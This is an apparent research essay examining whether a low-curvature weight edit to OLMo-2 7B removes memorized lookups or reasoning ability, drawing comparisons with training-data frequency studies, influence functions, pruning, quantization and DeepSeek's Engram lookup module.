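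Recall still operates when the prompt includes the passage, so recall and reading may both raise the score of "Benjamin". Replacing "Benjamin Britten" in the passage with another composer's name would separate the two effects, because each would then raise the score of a different name. If removing memorized text mainly damaged recall, the edited model should choose the name in the passage more often than the original model does.

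The table shows where the curvature edit could interfere with either route.

| Step | Route | Could the edit affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Combine "Peter" and "Grimes" | Both | Only if the model does this unusually late |
| Add stored information about the opera | Recall | Yes, for information that layers 23–25 add |
| Pick out the composer and move the name to the last position | Recall | Only in layers 24–31, where attention receives altered vectors |
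| Find the name in the passage and copy it | Reading | Only in layers 24–31, for the same reason |
| Raise the score of "Benjamin" | Both | Yes, directly |

The edit probably weakened contributions that only recall depends on, such as those from late neurons that respond to a particular name. It probably didn't break the model's general ability to output names, because it harmed open-book answers much less than closed-book ones. In the last step, both a copied name and a recalled name have to become the token "Benjamin", so damage to that general ability should have harmed both kinds of answer about equally, unless the model does most of its copying after layer 25.

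Another possibility is that copying produces a stronger signal. Suppose the edit lowers the score of "Benjamin" by the same amount in both cases. A copied name that leads its nearest rival by a wide margin will still rank first, but a weakly recalled one may not. Comparing the scores of the top two answers before and after the edit would show whether this happens, whereas a benchmark that marks answers only as right or wrong would not.

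### Facts fit a lookup table better than sums do

The lookup explanation is more convincing for facts than for arithmetic, because a model cannot work out from the title *Peter Grimes* that Britten composed it. At best, the model could guess from the English title that the composer was English. An edit that removes the stored association, or access to it, will stop the model from naming Britten.

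But the model stores some facts partly as combinations of reusable pieces rather than as separate rows in the table, since one neuron can support both John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. An edit that weakens one piece may affect several facts that share only an answer, so the failures would be less independent than the simplest version of the lookup explanation predicts. If the edited model wrongly answers several unrelated questions whose answer is "John", it has probably lost a shared piece.

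This also makes it hard to distinguish lookup from specialised computation in fact recall. If the keys are altered but the values are intact, the edited model could be described as having lost its stored facts or as having lost the means to find them. In either case it would fail an ordinary quiz question, but only in the second could another prompt still retrieve the fact. For example, if the edited model fails on "Who composed *Peter Grimes*?" but answers correctly when the question mentions Suffolk, where the opera is set, then the fact is still stored and the model has lost only one way of retrieving it.

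### Did open-book questions survive because attention was unedited?

Merullo and colleagues place open-book questions near the reasoning end of their spectrum, arguing that the task depends less on low-curvature components. A simpler explanation is that models read from a passage mostly with attention, which the researchers didn't edit. If so, editing the three MLP layers would spare open-book questions however the researchers chose the components.

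BSN is a useful comparison because it also switches off weights only in MLP layers but doesn't choose them by curvature. Retention on open-book TriviaQA was almost the same after both edits (93% and 95%), so only the harm to recall depends on the choice of edit. Many MLP edits would probably leave the model able to read facts from the prompt, as expected when attention is unedited.

The argument has limits. Both edits lowered the open-book score by a few points, so MLP layers make some difference to reading a fact from the prompt, or to the recall that supplements it. Attention in layers 24–31 was not edited, but it works on vectors that the edited MLPs have changed, so the edits can still affect it. OpenBookQA with the fact supplied also activated low-curvature components relatively weakly even within the edited layers, which fits Goodfire's account.

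Curvature could still explain part of why the ability to read from a prompt survives. Researchers could test this by applying the same procedure to the attention matrices, whose curvature K-FAC can also estimate. If deleting their low-curvature components stopped recitation but left copying intact, that would be good evidence that reading from a prompt uses high-curvature components. If copying also failed, the present result would mostly reflect which matrices the researchers chose to edit.

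### Logic tasks also depend on the prompt

The same doubt applies to logical reasoning. In web of lies, the prompt contains everything the model needs to know about who tells the truth. In Boar Etruscan, another test that Merullo and colleagues used, the model even has to work out the rules of an invented language, something like Pig Latin, from the prompt. Such tasks depend heavily on attention to bring the right pieces of text together, so here too the model might perform just as well after any edit to a few late MLP layers.

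Attention can't be the whole explanation, though, because arithmetic problems also supply their numbers in the prompt. When the edited model answered the sheep problem, it copied 20, 80 and 160 correctly into the final sum but got the total wrong. Multistep arithmetic and Boolean expressions require much the same copying from one line of a worked solution to the next, yet the edit severely harmed performance on arithmetic and had no measurable effect on Boolean expressions. Unedited attention explains why the model could still copy in both tasks, but not why it could still combine "True" with "False" when it could no longer reliably add 80 and 160.

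"And" and "or" each have only four possible combinations of inputs, so a model could store all eight results in a tiny table. It could look them up in any text that involves conditions, including computer code. Using the table so often might give it high average curvature, so logical reasoning could survive the edit even if it relies on stored results as much as arithmetic does.

Boolean logic may also survive the edit because the relevant operations happen in other layers. The activation ratios for Boolean expressions describe the task's vectors as they reach layers 23–25, but the model may already have computed the truth values by then. Replacing the entire output of the three MLPs with its average would test this directly. If the logic scores stayed the same, those MLPs would contribute nothing specific to the task, and we could not infer anything from its survival about the curvature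 of the components it uses.

### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

Some researchers have looked for the difference between reasoning and recall in a model's activations instead of its weights. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took questions that mainly require reasoning and questions that mainly require memory, and recorded the vector at the last token of each. At each layer $l$, they subtracted one average from the other:

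$$r^{(l)} = \text{mean}_{\text{reasoning}}\, h^{(l)} - \text{mean}_{\text{memory}}\, h^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the vector after layer $l$, and $r^{(l)}$ points from typical memory questions toward typical reasoning questions. This direction separated the two groups of questions in all four model families tested, including OLMo-2 7B, most clearly in the middle layers. The separation held across subjects, answer formats and languages.

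Questions that required more reasoning also tended to lie further along the direction. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each MMLU-Pro question required. In Llama 3 8B, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the question's position along the direction (1 would mean exactly the same order). Programming tasks, which need both abilities, fell near the boundary. Hong and colleagues report that adding a multiple of $r^{(l)}$ to the model's vectors improved its performance on reasoning tasks, so the direction has some influence on what the model does.

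This result orders the tasks differently from the curvature edit, although it seems at first to support a spectrum from memorization to reasoning. Hong and colleagues assigned GSM8K to the reasoning group and PopQA to the memory group, and OLMo-2 7B represents the two on opposite sides of the boundary, but the edit harmed performance on both. If low curvature and the memory side of this direction reflected the same property, the edit should have spared GSM8K.

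That would count against the lookup explanation of arithmetic if the direction measured how much a model relies on memory. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that it does. Nabi first compared competition mathematics problems with PopQA questions and found that question length alone was enough to tell the two groups apart about 96.5% of the time. A better comparison used 400 questions, half from two mathematics benchmarks and half from PopQA and TriviaQA, with similar lengths in both groups. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, one direction classified 99.75% of these questions correctly, but a simple classifier that saw only which words each question contained got 96%.

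The direction may therefore largely reflect the difference between mathematical and trivia vocabulary. The results across languages don't rule this out, because mathematics problems contain numerals in every language. Steering with the direction is better evidence that it matters, but adding a vector typical of mathematics questions could improve the model's answers to them without changing how much it relies on memory.

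Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. After this training, the direction that separated the two groups had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a perpendicular one. A newly fitted direction still separated the groups almost perfectly. So the two kinds of question are easy to tell apart from the model's activations, but the direction that separates them isn't fixed. Nabi didn't change any activations to test their effect, and a model with 0.6 billion weights may differ from the larger ones that Hong and colleagues studied.

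Knowing a direction in the activations also doesn't tell us which weights respond to it. Researchers could connect the two findings by feeding $r^{(l)}$ into the gate and up matrices of OLMo-2's layers 23–25 and measuring how much of the response comes from the components that the edit deletes. They would need to repeat this with questions matched for vocabulary, such as word problems that mention the same objects and numbers but differ in whether the model must calculate the answer or find it in the text.

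## Whether success depends on how often the answer was in the training data

If the lookup explanation is right, a model should do better on items that appeared more often in its training data, and the curvature edit should destroy the rare ones first. Researchers can check the first prediction by counting how often a fact or sum appears in the training text and comparing that count with the model's accuracy. So far, the evidence on the second prediction comes only from fact recall, not arithmetic.

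### Common and rare facts after the edit

Merullo and colleagues tested the edited OLMo-2 7B on Relations, a dataset with 26 kinds of fact, such as the largest city in a country or the lead singer of a band. The model kept 86% of its accuracy overall, but the losses varied widely by kind of fact. Accuracy on largest cities and lead singers changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model.

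They take this as a sign that the edit spares frequent facts. However, they didn't count the facts in OLMo-2's training text. They borrowed an ordering of the relations from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which studied an earlier OLMo model with different training data. The ordering only approximates frequency, because it ranks relations by how well one linear formula imitates the model's recall.

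Merullo, Smith and colleagues used eight examples of a relation, such as "plays the instrument", to fit the formula $o \approx Ws + b$. Here $s$ is the subject's vector in a middle layer, and $o$ is the final vector, from which the model predicts the answer. They used the formula to alter the vector for Miles Davis, for instance, and checked whether the model said "guitar" instead of "trumpet". They rated a relation as more linear the better such changes worked. They also searched about two trillion tokens of training text for sequences that contained both the subject and the answer. A relation's average count had a correlation of 0.82 with its linearity and 0.74 with the model's accuracy.

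Linearity therefore predicts frequency reasonably well, but frequency is only moderately good at predicting how well a model knows something. The earlier OLMo model got 84% of stars and their constellations right, even though they appeared together only about 21 times on average.

Because the relations are ranked by linearity, the result may reflect linearity itself rather than frequency. If one formula fits a whole relation, the model is doing much the same thing for every subject. The edit may have spared largest cities because the model recalls them all through a shared operation, and damaged chief executives because it stores each one separately. Linearity and frequency have a correlation of 0.82, so 26 relations are too few to separate the two explanations. The relations also differ in other ways, such as how often their answers change. Companies replace their chief executives, so the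 training text contains conflicting answers, whereas a country's largest city rarely changes. Comparing famous companies with obscure ones would be a fairer test of frequency, because the question would stay the same.

If frequency is the cause, that would fit the lookup and coarse-edit explanations equally well, because average curvature is low for anything the model rarely uses, whether a stored item or a rule. But the pattern counts against one form of the specialised-computation explanation. If the edit had damaged a mechanism that the model needs to recall any fact, accuracy on the largest cities should have fallen too.

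### Frequent and rare numbers

The case that models memorize arithmetic began with a study of how often numbers appear in training data, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested GPT-J and two smaller models, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. For each operation, they asked 5,000 questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. They then subtracted the accuracy for the rarest tenth of first numbers from the accuracy for the most common tenth.

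With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. It got 88.2% of additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers appeared in the Pile millions of times. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to reason about numbers should do about equally well on 23 and 24, but GPT-J's multiplication accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points.

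This is good evidence that frequency matters, but weak evidence that the model looks up stored answers, because that explanation depends on how often a particular sum appeared, and these counts are for single numbers. The gaps did grow, to 89.9 points for multiplication and 21.9 for addition, when the researchers counted how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct answer. But small and round numbers appear together most often, and they are also the easiest to multiply.

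*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tried to separate the effect of a number's frequency from the effect of its size in a different task, counting the items in a list. The models' accuracy followed how common the correct number was in web text more closely than how large it was. For a stricter comparison, the study picked out numbers up to 100 that were at least twice as common as the numbers one or two away from them. The same design would suit addition, since neighbouring numbers are about equally hard to add.

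A frequency effect can also occur in a model that calculates. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that the precision of the vectors a model uses for numbers explains a large part of its errors in elementary arithmetic. Adjusting those vectors toward a regular wave pattern reduced the errors. If models learn more precise vectors for common numbers, they will add them more accurately without having stored any sums. GPT-J's accuracy on additions depends on frequency even though it adds with helices.

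Results from small models also count against the idea that models look up sums in a memorized table. *Pythia* (2023) repeated the frequency test on models at successive stages of training. Models with fewer than a billion weights did badly on arithmetic even late in training, however often the numbers had appeared in the training data. A table of small sums needs only tens of thousands of weights, so lack of space can't explain the failure.

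### Tracing answers to the training text

Later studies compared several kinds of task in the same models. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, mainly used the Pythia models, which range from 13 million to 12 billion weights. They paired a phrase $q$ in each question with a phrase $a$ in its answer, and estimated from the training text how likely the second is given the first:

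$$P_{\text{text}}(a \mid q) = \frac{\text{documents containing both } q \text{ and } a}{\text{occurrences of } q}$$

They measure memorization as the rank correlation between this figure and the probability the model gives to the same answer phrase. A high correlation means that the model tends to give higher probabilities to answers that appear more often with the question's wording in the training text.

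The correlation was strongest on TriviaQA, weaker on MMLU (a set of exam questions), and not statistically significant in translation. Larger models scored higher on every task, but memorization by this measure increased with size only on TriviaQA. This fits the view that models store trivia answers item by item. The results are much less informative about arithmetic, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K word problems. Wang and colleagues therefore compared frequency with how closely a model's written solution resembled the reference solution, which is weak evidence of whether the model can add.

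In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a more capable model, the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 tuned to follow instructions, on the final equations from GSM8K solutions and on rarer versions of them. Its accuracy fell from 89.8% on the ordinary equations to 39.3% on the rarer ones when it worked step by step, and from 33.3% to 11.3% when it answered directly. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to reliance on memorized patterns. But they made the equations rarer by adding digits, turning whole numbers into decimals or rewriting them in base 2, and each of these changes also makes the equations harder to calculate.

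Their method for single tokens separates the two influences somewhat better. At each token, they took the model's 20 most likely candidates and compared each one's probability with how often it follows the preceding words in a training corpus. In one example, the model miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote that one kind was "appearing 5 times", a common sequence of words. Across tasks, this influence from the preceding words was the strongest of the three they measured for up to 67% of wrong tokens.

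A preference for common wording doesn't show that the model stored the answer, though. A model that calculates could still give a common wrong number when its calculation is uncertain. The frequencies are also only approximate. Li and colleagues counted them in Dolma 1.7, which they describe as OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, but according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, about 95% of the model's pretraining text came from a different web collection.

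#### Documents that influence many answers

The best evidence for a difference between facts and arithmetic comes from influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training document had counted slightly more. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied them to two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For a document $x$ and an answer whose log probability is $f$, the influence is

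$$I(x) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the loss on the document and $H$ is the curvature matrix of the average loss. If training on the document would move the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely, its influence is positive. Because the formula uses the inverse of $H$, low-curvature directions count for more. Ruis and colleagues estimated $H$ with a refinement of K-FAC and included only MLP weights, so their method should be sensitive to the kind of direction that the Goodfire edit deletes.

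The researchers gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, and ranked five million training documents of 512 tokens each by their influence on each answer. For the 7B model, the mathematical questions were two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and problems about the slopes of lines. The 35B model got the same slope problems, but simple equations to solve instead of the arithmetic.

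For the 7B model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the 35B model, the figures were 30% and zero. However, for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, the researchers found the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in less influential documents from the sample.

Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, but most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. The researchers report $p$-values below $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for many pairs of questions of the same mathematical type. With five million documents, however, a correlation of only 0.003 would be that significant, so the $p$-values are a poor measure of its strength. The researchers also describe one question's influences as strongly predictive of another's in three of the four combinations of model and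 task. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly showed no correlation. The 100 most influential documents included one that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from such documents instead of retrieving answers. They acknowledge that they examined only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, and may have missed rare documents that contain the answers. They consider this unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found are so relevant.

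Common sums are a more serious problem, because if 7 − 4 = 3 appears millions of times in the training text, no single document will have much influence on whether the model knows it, even if the model has memorized it. The factual questions were more obscure (one asked when the Beinecke Library opened), so a single document could matter much more.

The researchers also measured influence on the whole written solution, of which the digits are only a small part. A document that teaches the model to evaluate the brackets first would influence every two-step sum, regardless of where the model gets the answer to 7 − 4. The shared documents are therefore good evidence that models learn a general procedure for setting out a solution. The curvature edit left that ability intact in the sheep problem, where only the final addition failed.

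### The mathematics in OLMo-2's training data

OLMo-2's developers published its training data, so researchers can search it for the sums. The model first learned from 3.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text, then from 50 billion tokens of selected text in a stage called mid-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists the sources, and the table gives the main mathematical ones.

| Stage | Source | Tokens |
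|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Scientific papers from arXiv | 20.8 billion |
| Pretraining | OpenWebMath, web pages on mathematics | 12.2 billion |
| Pretraining | Algebraic Stack, mathematical code and proofs | 11.8 billion |
| Mid-training | Machine-written word problems, rewritten as conversations | 6.48 billion |
| Mid-training | Machine-written textbooks | 3.87 billion |
| Mid-training | Problems written for invented characters | 230 million |
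| Mid-training | Bare calculations and altered GSM8K problems | 28.7 million |

The three pretraining sources make up about 1% of that stage's data, though ordinary web pages also contain sums. Mathematics rises to 20.8% of the data in mid-training. During mid-training, the 7B model's score on GSM8K rose from 24.1% to 67.5%, while its score on TriviaQA rose only from 74.6% to 78.0%. Much of the arithmetic that the curvature edit damaged was therefore probably learned late in training, unlike most of the model's trivia.

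The last row includes 11 million tokens of bare calculations such as "77 * 14 = 1078". The developers say these dramatically reduced mistakes in individual steps of a solution. Such practice would help whether the model looks up memorized answers or calculates them.

Another of their experiments suggests that seeing the numbers isn't enough. They started with a set of machine-written word problems whose solutions were short computer programs, and added the numerical result to each line. Training on these programs lowered the score on 200 GSM8K questions from 28.5% to 25.0%. Training on the same material rewritten as explanations in plain language raised it to 65.5%. If the model mainly needed to see more calculations with their results, the programs should have helped too. (The rewritten version was also about twice as long, and GSM8K tests whether a model can write a solution in words as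 well as whether it can add.)

*Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) reports a similar jump on problems that subtract a larger number from a smaller one. The 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 got 3.7% of these right before instruction tuning and 99.5% afterwards. The study found such subtractions in the tuning data and suggests that they caused the gain. A gain that large seems more likely to come from learning to handle negative results than from learning individual answers, although the study doesn't test this.

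### How many sums would fit in a table

A model can learn a table of sums only if its training text includes the entries. A table of two-digit sums has 8,100 ordered pairs, and a table of three-digit sums has 810,000 (900 × 900). At 3.6 bits per weight, even the larger table would need only about 2.5 million weights, so a model has room for both, but its training text may not include all the entries.

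The source with the bare calculations has 725,000 documents, and its other parts are small, so it probably holds about 700,000 calculations. If a quarter of these were two-digit additions, each of the 8,100 pairs would appear about 20 times, not counting the sums in millions of word problems. If that quarter were three-digit additions instead, only about one pair in five would appear at all.

SimpleMath uses only two-digit numbers, and OLMo-2's training data very likely contains every one of those sums, most of them many times. The test therefore can't show whether the model looks up answers in a stored table or calculates them, since it would have been trained on the same sums either way.

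Success on new problems can be misleading for the same reason. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers trained a one-billion-weight version of OLMo-2 after replacing 0.09% of its data with chains of calculations. The model then solved problems with more steps than any it had trained on, and none of the test solutions appeared in its training data. This is good evidence that it learned a general procedure for working through the steps. However, all the arithmetic was modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Each operation therefore has only 23 × 23 = 529 possible pairs of numbers, and the model could have looked up each step in a small table.

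Longer numbers avoid this difficulty. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested Olmo 3, OLMo-2's successor, on addition of two-, four- and six-digit numbers, and searched for the problems in the public data used for its later training. The four- and six-digit problems had little exact overlap with that data. The search didn't cover the pretraining data, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a model is very unlikely to have seen most of them.

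None of these studies reports how often individual sums appear in OLMo-2's pretraining and mid-training text, and no count seems to have been published. The 10.7 billion tokens of mid-training mathematics would be a good place to start counting, especially because *Olmo 3* reuses all of them, so one count would apply to both models. The search would have to include sums written in words as well as digits, and sums inside longer solutions.

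Three-digit additions would then allow a comparison that SimpleMath can't, because some appear in the training text and many probably don't, even among sums with the same number of carries. If the curvature edit removed stored answers, the original model should do better on sums that appear in the training text, and the edit should reduce that advantage. If the original model does equally well on both groups, and the edit harms both equally, OLMo-2 isn't looking up three-digit sums as whole items. It could still be using a small table for single digits, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, because every longer sum in the training text also trains those entries.

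## What other ways of removing weights or memory damage first

OLMo-2's losses in arithmetic and fact recall may have little to do with curvature. Researchers delete or distort models' weights in many other ways, mostly to make models cheaper to run, and have recorded which abilities suffer. If fact recall and arithmetic usually go first, these abilities may simply be fragile, and their loss after the curvature edit would reveal little about the components it removed.

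### Recalled and copied facts after pruning

Pruning sets individual weights to zero. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned six open models with up to 33 billion weights, mainly using SparseGPT. For each task, they looked for the largest share of weights they could remove before average accuracy across four of the models fell by more than 5% of its original value.

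| What the model has to do | Test | Largest share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact | TriviaQA, WebQuestions | 30%, 40% |
| Find a fact in a passage | TriviaQA with text, NaturalQuestions | 50%, 60% |
| Answer from a passage that contradicts the real fact | DisentQA | 70% |
| Work out a rule from examples in the prompt | Three kinds of classification rule | 60–70% |

The contradicting passages are the strictest test of reading, because a model that answers from its weights gets the question wrong. In the last row, the model saw 32 labelled lists of four numbers and had to label another list. The researchers generated each labelling rule at random, so the model could not have stored the answer.

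Jin and colleagues pruned attention as well as MLP layers, and the models could still copy answers from a passage after they had begun to lose stored facts. The gap between closed-book and open-book questions therefore appears after pruning too. This makes it less likely that open-book performance survived the curvature edit only because the edit left attention alone.

In one model, the researchers also pruned the two kinds of layer separately. Removing 60% of the MLP weights harmed closed-book recall more than removing 60% of the attention weights, while the two did about equal harm to learning a rule from examples. (The MLP layers of this model contain about twice as many weights as its attention layers, so the comparison is not quite fair to them.)

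Smaller models show the same difference even with nothing removed. Within one model family, closed-book accuracy fell by more than 5% from 30 to 13 billion weights, but open-book accuracy stayed within 5% down to 6.7 billion. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model needs more weights for every additional fact, whereas a small, general mechanism may be enough to learn from the prompt. That is plausible for facts. By the same reasoning, a compact mechanism for addition should survive pruning well, but they did not test arithmetic.

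### Arithmetic after pruning and quantization

Later studies did test mathematics, which was even more fragile than recall. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) pruned Llama 3.1 8B with Wanda, another common method. The table shows how much of each ability the model retained as more weights were removed. The mathematics score combines GSM8K with harder competition problems, and the common sense score averages two multiple-choice tests.

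| Weights removed | Common sense | TriviaQA and LAMBADA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| 40% | 96% | 91% | 65% |
| 50% | 92% | 77% | 32% |
| 60% | 81% | 42% | 12% |

The middle column doesn't measure recall alone, because in LAMBADA the model predicts the last word of a passage and can use the rest of the passage to do so. Errors also accumulate over the many steps of a mathematics problem.

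Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, avoided the second problem by testing models on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the answer is a single digit and the model writes no working. When they removed a quarter of the layers from models in three families, average accuracy fell to 29%. Minitron, a published model made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 13% on these sums even after training on almost 100 billion more tokens, compared with 58% for the original.

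Removing layers one at a time showed that some were critical for mathematics, while summaries mostly stayed good. One pruned model made much the same kind of mistake as the edited OLMo-2 did in the sheep problem. The task was to find how many eggs a flock lays in a week after growing from four chickens to eight times that number, if each chicken lays six eggs a day. The model correctly found that there were 32 chickens and correctly chose to multiply by 6 and then by 7. But it gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548. Deleting low-curvature components is therefore not the only edit that can leave a model with a sound plan but wrong arithmetic.

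Quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a few values, usually does less harm than pruning. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in six models. With four bits per weight, the models kept most of their GSM8K score, but removing half the weights did much more damage. The models also kept broad subject knowledge better than obscure knowledge about particular characters, and pruning widened this gap.

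*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that quantization harms reading comprehension less than knowledge and common sense. That fits the general pattern, but the reading test uses yes-or-no questions, so lucky guesses hide part of the loss.

### Deleting small pieces can improve recall

A different kind of compression improved fact recall instead. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth Is in There*, used SVD to remove all but the largest components of individual weight matrices. In GPT-J, doing this to one MLP matrix near the end of the model raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from about 13% to about 24%. Facts that were rare in the training data improved most. The researchers suggest that the smaller components had been pushing the model away from the correct answer and toward common words or wrong answers of the right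 type.

They searched for the best matrix and amount of deletion separately for each task, so this result shows what is possible rather than what usually happens. Still, it is a counterexample to the idea that trimming late MLP layers must remove rare facts first. It also makes the missing benchmark scores for Merullo and colleagues' own SVD edit more interesting. That edit also deleted small pieces of late MLP matrices, and if it left fact recall intact, then recited text can be removed without removing facts.

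### Calibration text and the survival of arithmetic

SparseGPT and Wanda both run a small sample of text, called calibration text, through the model to determine which weights to remove. This text usually comes from C4, a collection of web pages. Xu and colleagues varied the text but kept the sample size at 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The table shows retention after SparseGPT removed 60% of the weights. MetaMath is a collection of worked mathematics problems, and the mixture has equal parts of general text, common sense, code and mathematics.

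| Calibration text | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA and LAMBADA | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA and LAMBADA | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 61% | 14% | 76% | 26% |
| GSM8K training problems | 51% | 49% | 64% | 69% |
| MetaMath | 46% | 52% | 54% | 79% |
| Mixture | 60% | 38% | 73% | 69% |

Changing the calibration text from web pages to mathematics more than tripled how much mathematics Llama retained after pruning, but somewhat lowered its scores on the other tests. The test problems weren't in the calibration text, and the advantage carried over to other mathematics benchmarks. The original model does arithmetic the same way whichever text the researchers use, so we can't infer from the size of the loss how it does arithmetic. These results are good evidence for the coarse-edit explanation as applied to pruning.

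It is less clear how far this result applies to the curvature edit. SparseGPT uses the calibration text both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the rest to compensate. Wanda, like the curvature edit, only chooses what to remove. With 40% of Llama's weights removed, switching the calibration text from C4 to GSM8K problems raised retention in mathematics from 68% to 87% under SparseGPT, but only from 64% to 73% under Wanda. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the adjustment. With 60% of weights removed by Wanda, Llama's retention in mathematics was at most 19% with any calibration sample in the main comparison, while Qwen's ranged from 27% to 53%.

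*Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) found that arithmetic text was at least as good as ordinary training text for calibration, but that calibrating on a task's own data didn't necessarily protect that task.

SparseGPT is also a closer relative of the curvature edit than it may seem. It tries to keep a layer's output on the calibration text unchanged, so it minimizes

$$\lVert WX - \widehat{W}X \rVert^2$$

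where $W$ is the original matrix, $\widehat{W}$ the pruned one, and the columns of $X$ are the layer's inputs. The curvature of this error depends only on the covariance of the inputs, which is one of the two matrices in K-FAC. SparseGPT therefore tends to remove weights that read from rarely used input directions. Similar losses after pruning and after the curvature edit could partly reflect this shared preference, so they don't establish that curvature is irrelevant.

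### Switching off a known lookup table

In an ordinary transformer, nobody knows in advance which weights work as a lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University, 2026) describes a model in which the lookup table is a separate module, called Engram, added to two of the 30 layers. At each position, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens and converts each sequence into row numbers in a large table. The same tokens always lead to the same rows, regardless of the rest of the text. A gate then compares the retrieved vector with the model's current vector and determines how much of the retrieved vector to add. The gate opens most at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "by the way".

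The researchers then switched the table off in the trained model and left everything else unchanged. This is the nearest thing to the deletion that the lookup explanation attributes to the curvature edit, because the deleted part is a lookup table by design. Retention was 29–44% on factual questions and 81–93% on reading comprehension. The other tests fell mostly in between:

| Type of task | Retention with the table off |
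|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 81–93% |
| Common sense | 81–85% |
| Exams that need knowledge | 72–78% |
| Code | 58–76% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67% |
| GSM8K | 62% |
| GSM8K-style problems in several languages (MGSM) | 44% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 36% |
| PopQA | 44% |
| TriviaQA | 29% |

Removing the lookup table harmed mathematics and recall much more than reading, which seems to support the lookup explanation. But Cheng and colleagues warn that, because the model always had the table during training, switching it off may add noise to complex tasks that draw on several abilities. They therefore focus on factual questions and reading comprehension, where the contrast is clearest.

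There is good reason to take the warning seriously for mathematics. Each row covers at most three tokens, so the table could hold information about a short sum but not the solution to a word problem. The table also does some of the work of recognizing names and phrases that early layers would otherwise do. By one measure of similarity, the vectors at layer 5 of the model with Engram most resemble those at about layer 12 of a similar model without it. Removing the table gives later layers less processed vectors than they learned to use, which could harm mathematics even if the table contained no sums.

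A large loss after deletion can overstate how much a task needs the deleted part. That similar model had the same number of weights and the same training data but no Engram table, and it scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, only slightly below the 50.7% of the model with one. Keeping only 29% of that score after deletion would leave about 15%. The table was therefore not essential for answering trivia questions, but during training the model came to rely on it for something it could have learned to do another way. Similarly, a large loss after the curvature edit shows that OLMo-2 relies on the deleted components for arithmetic, but not that arithmetic requires that kind of component.

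The order of the losses also differs. With Engram off, the model kept more of its GSM8K score than of its PopQA or TriviaQA score, while the edited OLMo-2 kept less of its GSM8K score (66%) than of its PopQA (74%) or TriviaQA (83%) score. If the curvature edit mainly deleted a general store of memorized items, facts should probably have suffered more than word problems, as they did with Engram off. This is only modest evidence against the lookup explanation, because OLMo-2 may store sums in places where it stores few facts. Switching off Engram, which is in layers 2 and 15, also disturbs far more of the later processing than editing layers 23–25 does.

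### Similar losses after random damage

Random damage is the cleanest comparison, because it doesn't select weights by curvature, size or use. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, randomly damaged eight models by adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, switching off neurons or removing layers. They also applied Wanda, SparseGPT and the quantization method GPTQ, and tested each model on 16 short-answer tasks.

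They found that one formula describes most of the results. If $c$ is the share of its above-chance score that a model keeps on a task, then

$$c \approx e^{-nh}$$

where $h$ is the strength of the damage, the same for every task, and $n$ is the fragility of the task. Suppose one task has a fragility of 1 and another has a fragility of 2. Damage that leaves 80% of the first score leaves 64% of the second, and stronger damage that leaves 50% of the first leaves 25% of the second. The second task always suffers more.

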